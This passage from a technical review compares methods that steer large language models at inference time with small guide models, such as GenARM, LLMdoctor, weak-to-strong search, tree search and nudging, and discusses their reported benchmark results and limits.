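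Xu and colleagues did not score answers written by the reward model alone, so the results can't show how close the guided 70B model's performance was to the reward model's own. They ran both 70B models at reduced numerical precision to save memory.

Best-of-16 sampling, a simpler way to use a 7B reward model, did surprisingly well. The large model writes 16 complete answers and a conventional reward model picks one, so it doesn't have to score fragments. With GPT-4 as the reference, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and the DPO-tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its much shorter answers, which score better on that measure. GenARM won when they compared the two directly. Best-of-16 also requires the large model to generate 16 times as much text.

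### LLMdoctor: a better-trained guide under the same rule

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, trace GenARM's shortfall to its training signal. One preference label covers a whole answer, so the reward model has to spread credit over every token, including words such as "and" that had nothing to do with the judge's choice. Their method looks for the tokens that matter before it trains the guide:

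1. It prompts the frozen model in two ways, once to be helpful and thorough and once to be a lazy assistant that loses points for giving detail.
2. For each token in the preference data, it measures how far the two prompts push the token's log-probability apart. Tokens with small differences get a reward of zero. The others get a positive reward if they come from a preferred answer and a negative one if they come from a rejected answer.
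3. It trains a small guide, the "doctor", so that the probability of every stretch of text matches the change in estimated value from its start to its end.

On the Tulu 2 test, a 7B doctor model scored higher than DPO at all three sizes. At 70B, its length-controlled win rate was 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO. That gap is equivalent to about four of the 805 prompts, so the result is evidence that the doctor model matched DPO, but not that it did better. Matching DPO would still be a clear improvement on GenARM at that size.

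Further tests with 7B models support the explanation about credit. LLMdoctor had a 61.0% win rate against DPO on the Helpful-Harmless prompts, counting each tie as half a win. Giving every token a reward lowered the win rate to 56.6%, and replacing the whole training procedure with a simple regression on log-probability differences lowered it to 52.8%. GenARM scored 52.3% in the same study.

Shen and colleagues also argue that methods like GenARM have a built-in ceiling. They prove that as the guidance weight α grows without limit, the guided model always picks the guide's most probable token. But the proof also applies to their own method, LLMdoctor, because it multiplies in its guide's probabilities by the same rule and the proof doesn't depend on how the guide was trained. The proof also doesn't establish a ceiling at ordinary weights. Suppose the guide gives one token a probability of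 0.5 and another 0.4, while the large model makes the second three times as probable as the first. The first token becomes the more probable of the two only when α exceeds about 4.9, and LLMdoctor uses 0.8. At a very high weight, the steering formula instead picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning, which may not be the tuned guide's most probable token.

### Two preferences at once, from 7B to 65B

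GenARM can also combine reward models. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and applied both to a frozen 65B Alpaca model, each with its own weight. Changing these weights produced a range of compromises between the two aims. They lacked the resources to tune the 65B model directly, so they could not measure how much better those compromises could have been.

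*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate guides with one that takes the desired balance between aims as an input. A small matrix inside the guide changes with the requested weights. Training samples many balances, so the guide learns the conflicts between aims, which are absent when guides are trained separately. The table gives two measures, both computed from the scores of automatic reward models. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score combinations that a method's best compromises match or beat. The match score averages the rewards after weighting them by the requested balance. MOD-w2s, a rival method, uses small DPO-tuned models as guides.

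| Guide → frozen model | Method | Hypervolume | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B → 7B, two aims | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 |
| | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 |
| 7B → 65B, two aims | MOD-w2s | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
| | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |
| 1.1B → 7B, three aims | MOD-w2s | 42.9 | 0.92 |
| | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 |
| | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 |

With 7B guides, both methods did better when the frozen model was larger, so the guide did not limit it to 7B-level results on these measures. PARM's hypervolume was only 6% higher than GenARM's at 65B, but 85% higher with the 1.1B guides, on a task with three aims. Neither comparison includes the unguided frozen model. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a successor that shares more of the guide's parameters between aims, raised hypervolume by a further 9.1% on the two-aim task when a smaller guide steered a larger model.

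### Does the large model keep its abilities?

All these results measure preference, as judged by GPT-4 or automatic reward models. Such judges may favour an answer for its tone or layout even if it contains mistakes, so a guide could raise the win rate while making the large model less accurate or worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues left mathematical reasoning and coding to future work, and the LLMdoctor experiments measured only preference and text diversity.

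GenARM had a worrying result in a translation test on Chinese literary texts. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a reward model of the same size. The preference data paired the best and worst of three models' translations of each paragraph. An automatic metric scored translation quality, and a second measure gave the share of sentences with no counterpart in the other language, a sign that the model had skipped or invented text.

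| Translation quality (unmatched sentences) | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.4 (10.5%) | 86.3 (4.2%) | 89.0 (4.4%) |
| Tuned by imitation | 93.5 (0.3%) | 89.1 (1.9%) | 93.5 (0.2%) |
| Tuned with DPO | 90.2 (1.3%) | 82.2 (6.6%) | 93.5 (0.0%) |
| Guided by GenARM | 61.2 (34.7%) | 55.7 (39.5%) | 61.0 (34.6%) |

Guidance lowered the model's score by between 23 and 31 points, and more than a third of the sentences no longer had a counterpart. The guide was the same size as the large model, so its size can't explain this. The preference data can't fully explain it either, because DPO improved results on two of the three language pairs. Wang and colleagues blame errors that accumulate when a method steers a long text one token at a time.

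The training loss suggests another cause. It depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss while making both translations less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. A reward model can therefore rank translations well but translate poorly. GenARM multiplies in the reward model's full probabilities, without dividing by an untuned guide's probabilities to cancel any part of them.

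The test has weaknesses, since Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and losses this large may reflect a badly chosen guidance weight more than a limit of the approach. Token-level guidance doesn't always damage translation. Rashid and colleagues guided a 2B model with a reward model of the same size. Training the reward model on fragments raised the BLEU score for English-to-German translation from 31.7 to 33.2, while ARGS lowered it to 29.4. Both changes were smaller than the standard errors of about 3.5 points.

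Wang and colleagues also tested programming, but they left GenARM out of those tests because they considered token-by-token guidance unsuitable for programs, which work or fail as a whole. The steering formula's results on HumanEval show that such guidance can improve code, so the omission leaves a gap in the evidence on GenARM.

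## Weak-to-strong search: ranking the large model's own drafts

The steering formula and GenARM both change the probability of each next token. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of small guide models to choose among continuations written by the large model, without changing the large model's probabilities. In the paper's main test, most of the large models already scored higher than the guides, so becoming more like the guides would have made them worse.

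The algorithm, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of drafts it keeps (W), the number of continuations it samples for each draft (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

1. The large model extends each kept draft K times, by L tokens, which gives W × K longer drafts. In the first round, every draft starts from the bare prompt.
2. Both guides read each draft, and the program computes

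   score = log(tuned guide's probability of the draft) − log(untuned guide's probability of the draft)

3. The program keeps the W drafts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until the kept drafts are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

For Llama 3 70B, Zhou and colleagues kept two drafts and sampled two continuations of each, in chunks of 30 tokens. Best-of-N sampling is the special case in which a single chunk covers the whole answer.

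The score is the guides' implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues justify discarding unfinished drafts with an identity from Rafailov and colleagues, which implies that the score measures how promising a text is so far. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a draft's score is an average of the final score over all the ways the untuned guide might finish the text, weighted towards the best endings. In the search, however, the large model finishes the text.

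### What ranking can and can't change

The large model samples every token in the answer. Choosing among n drafts can make a continuation at most n times as probable, because the large model has to generate it at least once. The steering formula has no such limit and can promote nonsensical tokens, a risk that ranking largely removes.

It gives much less protection against plausible mistakes. In the opening section's example, the guides' ratio was highest for the wrong answer. If the three options are complete answers, best-of-N picks the wrong one whenever it appears among the drafts:

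| Probability of the wrong answer | Large model alone | Formula, α = 1 | Formula, α = 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer at 0.70, wrong at 0.20 | 20% | 41% | 66% | 59% | 97% |
| Right answer at 0.95, wrong at 0.02 | 2% | 5% | 13% | 8% | 28% |

With 16 drafts, ranking does more harm here than the formula does at either weight.

The limit can also be stated as a KL divergence from the large model. Researchers often treat a small divergence as a sign that a model has kept its abilities. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

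KL(best-of-n, large model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 for four drafts and 1.84 for 16. The true value can be much lower. If the large model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many drafts it writes.

When the program chooses among drafts after every chunk, the bound applies to each choice. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply the bound by the number of chunks. With four drafts per round, the bound for a 300-token answer is 6.4 with 30-token chunks and 38 with five-token chunks. They restricted their comparisons to values below 10 because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Their bound assumes that one draft survives each round, so it is only a rough guide to Zhou and colleagues' version, but it does show that shorter chunks weaken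 the protection.

Ranking can only choose among the drafts the large model writes, which limits what the small model can change. For example, unlike proxy-tuning, ranking can't get the large model to mark its answers with four hash signs unless one of the drafts already contains them.

Weak-to-strong search needs little access to the large model. The program turns each draft into plain text, which the small models split into their own tokens, so the vocabularies needn't match. The method also doesn't need the large model's probabilities, so it works through a commercial interface that can continue a half-written answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens because the interface had to reprocess the whole text for each new chunk.

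### Models already better than their guides

Zhou and colleagues tested two pairs of 7B guides on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4-turbo as both the judge and the opponent. The tuned guides, Zephyr and Tulu 2 DPO, had length-controlled win rates of 13.2% and 9.5%. The table gives the same measure for the large models, all of which were already instruction-tuned. "Formula" is the steering formula at the best of four weights, which required a shared vocabulary and so worked only for Llama 2. Best-of-N and search both had 16 drafts to choose from for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others.

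| Large model | Alone | Zephyr: formula | Zephyr: best-of-N | Zephyr: search | Tulu: formula | Tulu: best-of-N | Tulu: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 | – | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 | – | 36.0 | 39.1 |
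| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 | – | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Search improved every model with either guide. Llama 3 70B gained 3.5 points with Zephyr as the guide, equivalent to about 28 of the 805 prompts, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single result. The extra computing alone doesn't explain the gains, because an ordinary beam search on the large models' own probabilities made two of the four models slightly better and two slightly worse.

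The Tulu guide produced the best result for Llama 3 70B, although preference tuning had raised the guide's own length-controlled win rate by only 0.4 points. Ranking only requires a small model to recognise the better answer, which it can apparently do even when it couldn't have written that answer itself.

On Llama 2 70B chat, the steering formula scored 15.5% with the Zephyr guide and 16.6% with the Tulu guide, compared with 16.2% for the large model alone. The drop with Zephyr amounts to about five prompts, too few to show that the formula made the model worse, but the formula brought no clear benefit with either guide. On Llama 2 7B chat, the formula with Zephyr scored lower than both the large model and the guide.

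Zhou and colleagues conclude that the formula and best-of-N "mainly interpolate between weak and strong models". This fairly describes most of the formula's scores, but not those of best-of-N, which beat both the guide and the large model in eight of ten cases. For GPT-3.5, best-of-N alone achieved most of the gain that search did with either guide.

Search's advantage over the formula also depends partly on the judge. Two automatic reward models scored the same answers, and for Llama 2 70B with the Tulu guide, both rated the formula above search. Zhou and colleagues couldn't reproduce the guides' training, so they didn't tune the large models directly. Their results show that search can exceed the guide's level, but not what share of the gap to a directly tuned large model it closed.

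### Sentiment and summaries

In earlier tests, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 guides with 124 million parameters to steer models with up to 8 billion. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model supplied the preferences for training the guides and also scored the results.

Search clearly beat the formula on summaries, where it nearly matched direct tuning. On sentiment, the formula did better wherever the models' vocabularies allowed its use, with α set to 4, the highest of the five weights tried. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a positive review needs only small changes of wording, such as "love" in place of "hate", which the formula can make by adjusting single tokens. A summary depends on longer stretches of text.

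Their tests of the search settings support this explanation. Sentiment results were best with short chunks and with a single draft kept and extended 16 different ways. Summaries did better with chunks of intermediate length and eight surviving drafts, which makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor opening. The strength of steering may matter too. At α = 4, the formula makes a token whose probability doubled in tuning 16 times as probable before rescaling, and it does this at every token. Choosing among 16 drafts every five tokens can't steer as strongly. The comparison also favoured the formula somewhat, since the researchers chose its weight from the results but kept the search settings fixed.

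Other work confirms that choosing chunk by chunk uses drafts more efficiently than choosing among whole answers. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer drafts, using a small model trained to score unfinished text. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens at a time beat choosing among 16 complete answers. But *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that beam search on a log-ratio reward got rapidly worse as the number of beams grew, unless the search applied a threshold based on the model's uncertainty.

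### Questions with right answers

Zhou and colleagues left open whether their method can help on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a better style isn't enough to make an answer correct. Later studies suggest that a pair of small models can help choose among finished solutions but is less reliable at judging unfinished ones.

Yuan and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They scored each step of a solution by the log-ratio and ranked solutions by their lowest-scoring step. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct solved 63.2% alone, 71.8% when the 8B model chose the best of four solutions, and 72.2% when it chose the best of 64. The trained 8B model solved only 25.8% itself, down from 45.2% before this training, so its ability to rank solutions depended little on its ability to write them.

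Most of that gain didn't depend on the training. When Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by the untrained 8B model's probabilities alone, the 70B model still reached 69.6% with four solutions and 71.0% with 64. Training mattered much more for a weaker model, Mistral 7B. Its score with 64 solutions rose from 9.6% to 18.4% using the untrained scorer and to 28.8% using the trained pair.

The results are worse when a log-ratio directs the search step by step. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of scorer in beam search on two sets of mathematics problems. The log-ratio scorer came last in 23 of 24 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the solutions, its accuracy on one set fell from 38.7% with eight drafts to 34.1% with 100. The fall shows that more drafts gave a poor scorer more chances to choose badly, as in the best-of-16 example above.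 It doesn't prove that the search did worse than no search, because the paper doesn't report that baseline. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a rival scorer.

A direct test of step-by-step judgement supports this. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) measured how well log-ratio scores identify errors in mathematical reasoning. The scores averaged only 24 to 25 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The difficulty also arises with other kinds of scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model graded partial answers from 0 to 100 to guide a beam search. The search beat direct generation in most comparisons, but not when Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions.

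### Tree search with guides of 0.5B and 1B

Beam search can't return to a draft once it has discarded it, so one bad score can eliminate the best answer. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The program stores the drafts as a tree with the prompt at its root and repeats four steps:

1. It follows the most promising branch to a draft that it hasn't yet extended.
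2. The large model writes several continuations of that draft, each starting with a different likely token.
3. The guides score each continuation by its log-ratio.
4. The program passes the best score back along the branch to the root.

To choose a branch, it computes

priority = best score found on the branch + c × P × √(visits to parent) / (1 + visits to branch) × (1 + w × H)

P is the large model's average probability for the tokens in the chunk, H is the uncertainty in its prediction of what comes next, and c and w are fixed settings. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely visited, particularly where H is high. At the end, the program compares complete answers from the best branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

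Ding and colleagues steered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on everyday instructions, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B as guides. Two reward models, OASST and UltraRM, scored the answers. The table shows how many of the eight models scored lower with guidance than without it.

| Guide and scorer | Best-of-N | Chunk-level beam search | Tree search |
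|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, OASST | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1B, UltraRM | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5B, OASST | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5B, UltraRM | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guidance can therefore make results worse even when the large model writes every token. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, chunk-level beam search improved every model with 7B guides, but with the 0.5B guide it lowered most scores on one measure and half on the other. Tree search was much safer. Some of the losses may be noise, since the unguided scores differ between the two sets of tests, by a full point in one case.

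The main problem with the 0.5B guide may be its small gain from instruction tuning rather than its size. Tuning raised its score on the OASST scale by only 0.23, compared with 1.46 for the 1B guide. If the tuned and untuned versions are that close in quality, the log-ratio between them carries little information about which draft is better.

On the sentiment task, tree search with a 124-million-parameter guide raised Llama 3 8B's score from 2.25 to 4.78, compared with 4.82 for direct tuning. Across the five models that Ding and colleagues also tuned directly, it closed between 89% and 103% of the gap between the untuned and tuned versions, and every guided model beat the guide's own score of 4.09. On summaries, where the guide itself scored only 0.12, chunk-level beam search lowered Llama 2 7B chat's score from 2.14 to 1.33, while tree search raised it to 2.78. These comparisons give tree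 search an advantage, because Ding and colleagues tuned its settings for each task but kept those of beam search fixed.

### The cost of writing drafts

All these methods discard some of the text the large model writes. With four drafts per round, a 300-token answer requires the large model to generate about 1,200 tokens, and with 16 drafts, about 4,800. The steering formula requires only 300, plus two passes through a small model for each token. The large model can write the drafts in parallel, so adding drafts increases the delay less than it increases the computation.

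Scoring adds little time when the guides are much smaller than the large model, because they can process a whole chunk in one pass. In Yuan and colleagues' best-of-N tests, scoring with two 8B models added 22% to the time a 70B model took to generate solutions. It added 142% when an 8B model generated the solutions.

Ding and colleagues estimate that each round of tree search takes one pass through the large model plus one small-model pass per continuation. This estimate is too low for chunks longer than one token, because the large model needs a pass for every token it writes and scoring each continuation requires both small guide models. They acknowledge the overhead but give no running times. Tree search is also harder to parallelize, because each round needs the scores from the previous one.

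## Nudging: letting the guide speak only where the large model is unsure

The guides adjust every token in the steering formula but write none in draft ranking. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a small tuned guide write a word whenever the large model is unsure how to continue, while the large model writes everything else. The method inserts the guide's word unchanged, so it needs no arithmetic on logits and no untuned guide. Its rationale is that tuning changes only a few tokens, mostly where the untuned model was uncertain.

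### How few tokens tuning changes

The claim that tuning changes few tokens comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Llama 2 7B chat answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then gave the untuned Llama 2 7B the same text up to each token and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The untuned model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three mostly set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or helped phrase a refusal. The differences shrank as the answers went on.

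These figures measure what the untuned model would predict next if the chat model had written everything so far. They don't show that the untuned model could have written the answer alone, or how much each changed token matters.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) measured how much the tokens where tuned and untuned models disagree affect results in mathematics. The team compared Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using the SimpleRL and DAPO recipes. The trained and original models made nearly identical predictions at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and 83% for DAPO. The team then had one model write each solution and let the other choose tokens only where their predictions diverged. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

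| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Untuned | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Untuned | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Untuned | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few tokens accounted for nearly all the gain in mathematical skill, even though most of the swapped tokens looked like reasonable alternatives. Tuning can therefore affect more than style even when it changes few tokens. Tuning by imitation changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so the sparsity also depends on the kind of training.

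### Finding those tokens in advance

Fei and colleagues tested whether these positions could be identified from the large model's own probabilities. They collected answers from the directly tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B to 200 prompts from each of GSM8K, MMLU and just-eval-instruct, a set of mostly everyday requests. They counted a position as changed by tuning if the tuned model's choice was outside the untuned model's top three.

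On GSM8K, when Llama 2 70B gave its most probable token less than a 10% chance, its prediction differed from its chat version's more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top token's probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of all tokens but included over 80% of those where the two models' predictions differed.

The threshold also catches tokens that tuning does not change. If tuning changes 5% to 8% of tokens, roughly the range in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, the changed tokens make up between about a third and three-fifths of those below the threshold. The untuned model is unsure about the rest for some other reason.

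Nudging also needs the small guide to choose roughly what a large tuned model would choose. At the changed positions on GSM8K, the large tuned model's choice was among the guide's top three 83% of the time for Llama 2 and 88% for Gemma 2. On the other two tests, the figures for these families were between 58% and 70%. For OLMo, they were between 38% and 47% on all three tests. Nudging uses only the guide's first choice, which must match the large model's choice less often than these figures.

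### The algorithm and its threshold

The program repeats these steps, with γ as the threshold:

1. The large model computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. If the most probable token has a probability of at least γ, the program adds it to the answer.
3. Otherwise, the guide reads the prompt and the answer so far and writes up to 16 tokens. The program keeps the first word and discards the rest.
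4. If the guide ends the answer within those 16 tokens, the program keeps all of them and stops.

The guide contributes whole words because the large model could turn a single token into a different word. When the guide contributed only "Sure", Llama 2 70B would complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Working in words also lets the two models have different vocabularies. Step 4 gives the guide control of the ending, which may include the final answer to a problem.

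α sets how strongly a guide influences the large model, while γ sets how often it intervenes. With γ at 0.4, nudging keeps the large model's choice if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.48 and a wrong one 0.42. The steering formula can reverse that narrow preference even at a low α. When the large model's top probability is below γ, however, nudging replaces its choice completely with the guide's.

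Fei and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9 on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The guide's share of the text rose slowly with γ, and results stayed strong between 0.2 and 0.5. They recommend 0.3 or 0.4, at which the guide usually produced about 10% of the final text.

### Results with small guides

The main experiments used 11 tests, with no worked examples in the prompts. The guides were Llama 2 7B chat, Gemma 2 2B Instruct and OLMo 1B Instruct. In the coin-flip test, a model works out which way up a coin ends after several people flip it or leave it alone. In the last-letters test, it joins the last letters of several words.

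| % correct | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | Dates | Coin flip | Last letters | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B alone | 10.0 | 26.6 | 78.3 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 1.3 | 33.8 |
| 7B guide alone | 25.5 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 33.9 | 45.0 | 7.3 | 42.5 |
| 70B nudged | 46.2 | 57.4 | 75.9 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 38.7 | 57.9 |
| 70B directly tuned | 48.5 | 57.4 | 77.6 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B alone | 6.7 | 17.7 | 24.2 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
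| 2B guide alone | 63.8 | 57.5 | 78.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 | 4.7 | 55.7 |
| 27B nudged | 74.6 | 66.8 | 88.9 | 49.9 | 42.7 | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| 27B directly tuned | 85.4 | 75.1 | 92.7 | 69.6 | 11.3 | 82.0 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B alone | 18.8 | 22.5 | 37.1 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| 1B guide alone | 10.2 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 7B nudged | 24.2 | 41.3 | 47.0 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 40.8 |
| 7B directly tuned | 14.1 | 49.8 | 60.3 | 9.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

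On average, nudged Llama 2 and OLMo slightly outscored the directly tuned models, and nudged Gemma 2 closed 93% of the gap. These averages depend heavily on two puzzles, the coin-flip and last-letters tests. The directly tuned Llama and Gemma models lost most of the marks on the coin-flip test because they tended to answer that the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails up. Without the two puzzles, direct tuning leads for Llama 2 by 61.6 to 60.0 and for Gemma 2 by 80.6 to 71.6. Nudged OLMo still leads, mainly because nudging raised its score on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 71.1%, compared with 32.8% for the directly tuned model.

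The advantage of direct tuning over nudging is clearest for Gemma 2. On GSM8K, MMLU and the date questions, nudging scored about halfway between the guide and the directly tuned model.

In these tests, the nudged model scored below the large model alone in only four of the 33 comparisons, and it never scored below both the large model and the guide. The largest proportional loss was with OLMo on date questions.

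The untuned scores are again very low because the prompts contained no examples. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the untuned Gemma 2 27B four worked examples and measured 82.6% on GSM8K, 8 points above the nudged score. Llama 2 70B also did better with worked examples (56.8%) than with nudging (46.2%).

Fei and colleagues compared nudging with prompting, using the three fixed conversational examples from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* as the prompt. Nudging scored higher on average, with 57.9 to 46.6 for Llama 2 and 70.3 to 59.8 for Gemma 2. But the prompt did better on MMLU and ARC for both models, by 1 to 7 points, which suggests that the guide's words made the large models somewhat less accurate on knowledge questions. GPT-4o rated the two methods about equally on everyday requests.

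### Against proxy-tuning and plain averaging

Fei and colleagues compared three methods on 200 questions per test. Plain averaging takes the mean of the large model's and the guide's probabilities, using the top five tokens from each.

| Average of 11 tests | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Plain averaging | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |

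Nudging had the best average in every model family, but it did not win every test. For Gemma 2, proxy-tuning was ahead on commonsense questions and all three arithmetic tests, including GSM8K by 78.5 to 76.5. It scored only 25.3 on last letters to nudging's 86.0, which accounts for more than half of nudging's 9.7-point lead in the average. With 200 questions, differences of a few points on a single test mean little.

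The conditions also favoured nudging. Fei and colleagues chose the γ that gave the best results for each family and restricted proxy-tuning to tokens in the top 100 of all three models.

In the nudging paper's test, nudging took 286 seconds to answer 100 GSM8K problems and proxy-tuning took 5,330, making nudging 18.6 times as fast. Most of this gap arose because the models ran through an interface that reprocessed the whole text at every call. Liu and colleagues' local version of proxy-tuning took only about 1.5 times as long as a directly tuned 70B model. With a similar local setup, nudging generated text at 0.87 times the speed of Llama 2 70B alone, so its real speed advantage over proxy-tuning is much smaller.

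### Which model's size matters

Fei and colleagues next varied the sizes of the guide and the large model within the Gemma 2 family, testing on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC. Enlarging the guide alone brought only marginal gains, but enlarging the large model alone improved results substantially. For all three tests, they conclude that a small guide is enough and that the core abilities come from pre-training.

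If that holds for the 27B model, the guide's size can't explain why nudging scored 10.8 points below direct tuning on GSM8K. Much of the gap would have to come from tokens the untuned model generates with high confidence, which no guide can change.

How well a guide from another model family works seems to depend on the task. The table shows the results of nudging Gemma 2 27B with each of three guides.

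| Guide | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, nudged | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

The choice of guide changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points and the GSM8K score by 31 points. On GSM8K, the combined scores ranked in the same order as the guides' own scores, and the smallest guide did best. The large model seems to determine the result on knowledge questions, while the result on multi-step arithmetic also seems to depend on how good the guide is, regardless of its size.

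With Llama 3, nudging hit a different limit, sometimes scoring below one of the two models it combined. With an 8B guide, the nudged 70B model solved 68.5% of GSM8K problems, fewer than the guide's 73.3% and the directly tuned model's 82.8%. It also scored below the guide on both other arithmetic tests. On ARC, it scored 84.3%, compared with 89.6% for the large model alone. Fei and colleagues explain that Llama 3's tuning deliberately strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding, so the small tuned model was better at these tasks than the large untuned one. Under nudging, the large model still generated most of the text. Tuning of this kind has since become common, so the Llama 2 results are a poor indication of how well nudging works on newer models.

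### When the large model is unsure for another reason

Nudging works best when the large model is uncertain about style but not substance. On a hard problem, it may instead be uncertain about which step comes next. Suppose it gives the right operation a probability of 0.38 and a wrong one 0.30, and the guide ranks the wrong one first. If γ is 0.4, the large model's top probability falls below it, so the guide's choice goes into the text and the large model continues from the mistake.

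The GSM8K results for the three guides would fit this account, since a guide that wrote only stylistic words would not need to be good at arithmetic. They don't prove it, because a weak guide may also be worse at getting the large model to show its working.

Fei and colleagues report one clear failure, on a prompt asking for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama 2 70B alone produced a repetitive list of mostly Y-words. With nudging, it wrote "You are a helpful assistant." The guide could not follow the instruction either, and its words kept the large model from making even a partial attempt.

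The large model's top probability can also be low because there are several good ways to say the same thing. Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, argue that this ambiguity makes confidence a badly motivated criterion. For example, a large model might give its preferred wording of the right answer a probability of 0.38, spread most of the rest over equivalent wordings and leave 0.05 for a wrong answer. Nudging with a threshold of 0.4 would let the guide choose instead. With the guides from the opening section's example, the steering formula would put the wrong answer ahead of the preferred wording only if α were above about 2.1.

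Hammal and colleagues show that nudging and the steering formula both amount to sampling from similar models, but with different rules for rejecting the large model's token. Their own rule, which they describe as a conservative bet on confidence, beat earlier methods on several datasets. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* describes a method that uses both uncertainty and signals about content to choose which of two models writes a token.

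The opposite error is failing to intervene when the large model is confident but its prediction should change. In *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO training changed many predictions that the untuned model had been confident about. A threshold on the large model's probability would miss these. This could help explain the Llama 3 results. A small number of tokens may be enough to transfer mathematical skill, but low confidence doesn't reliably identify them.

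### Sparse junction steering

Uncertainty may still be the best simple signal available. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared it with several alternatives. Their guide is a value model, which reads a partial answer and predicts how good the finished answer will be. At the steps it steers, the program scores the large model's ten most probable tokens and applies

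guided probability ∝ large model's probability × exp(α × predicted value)

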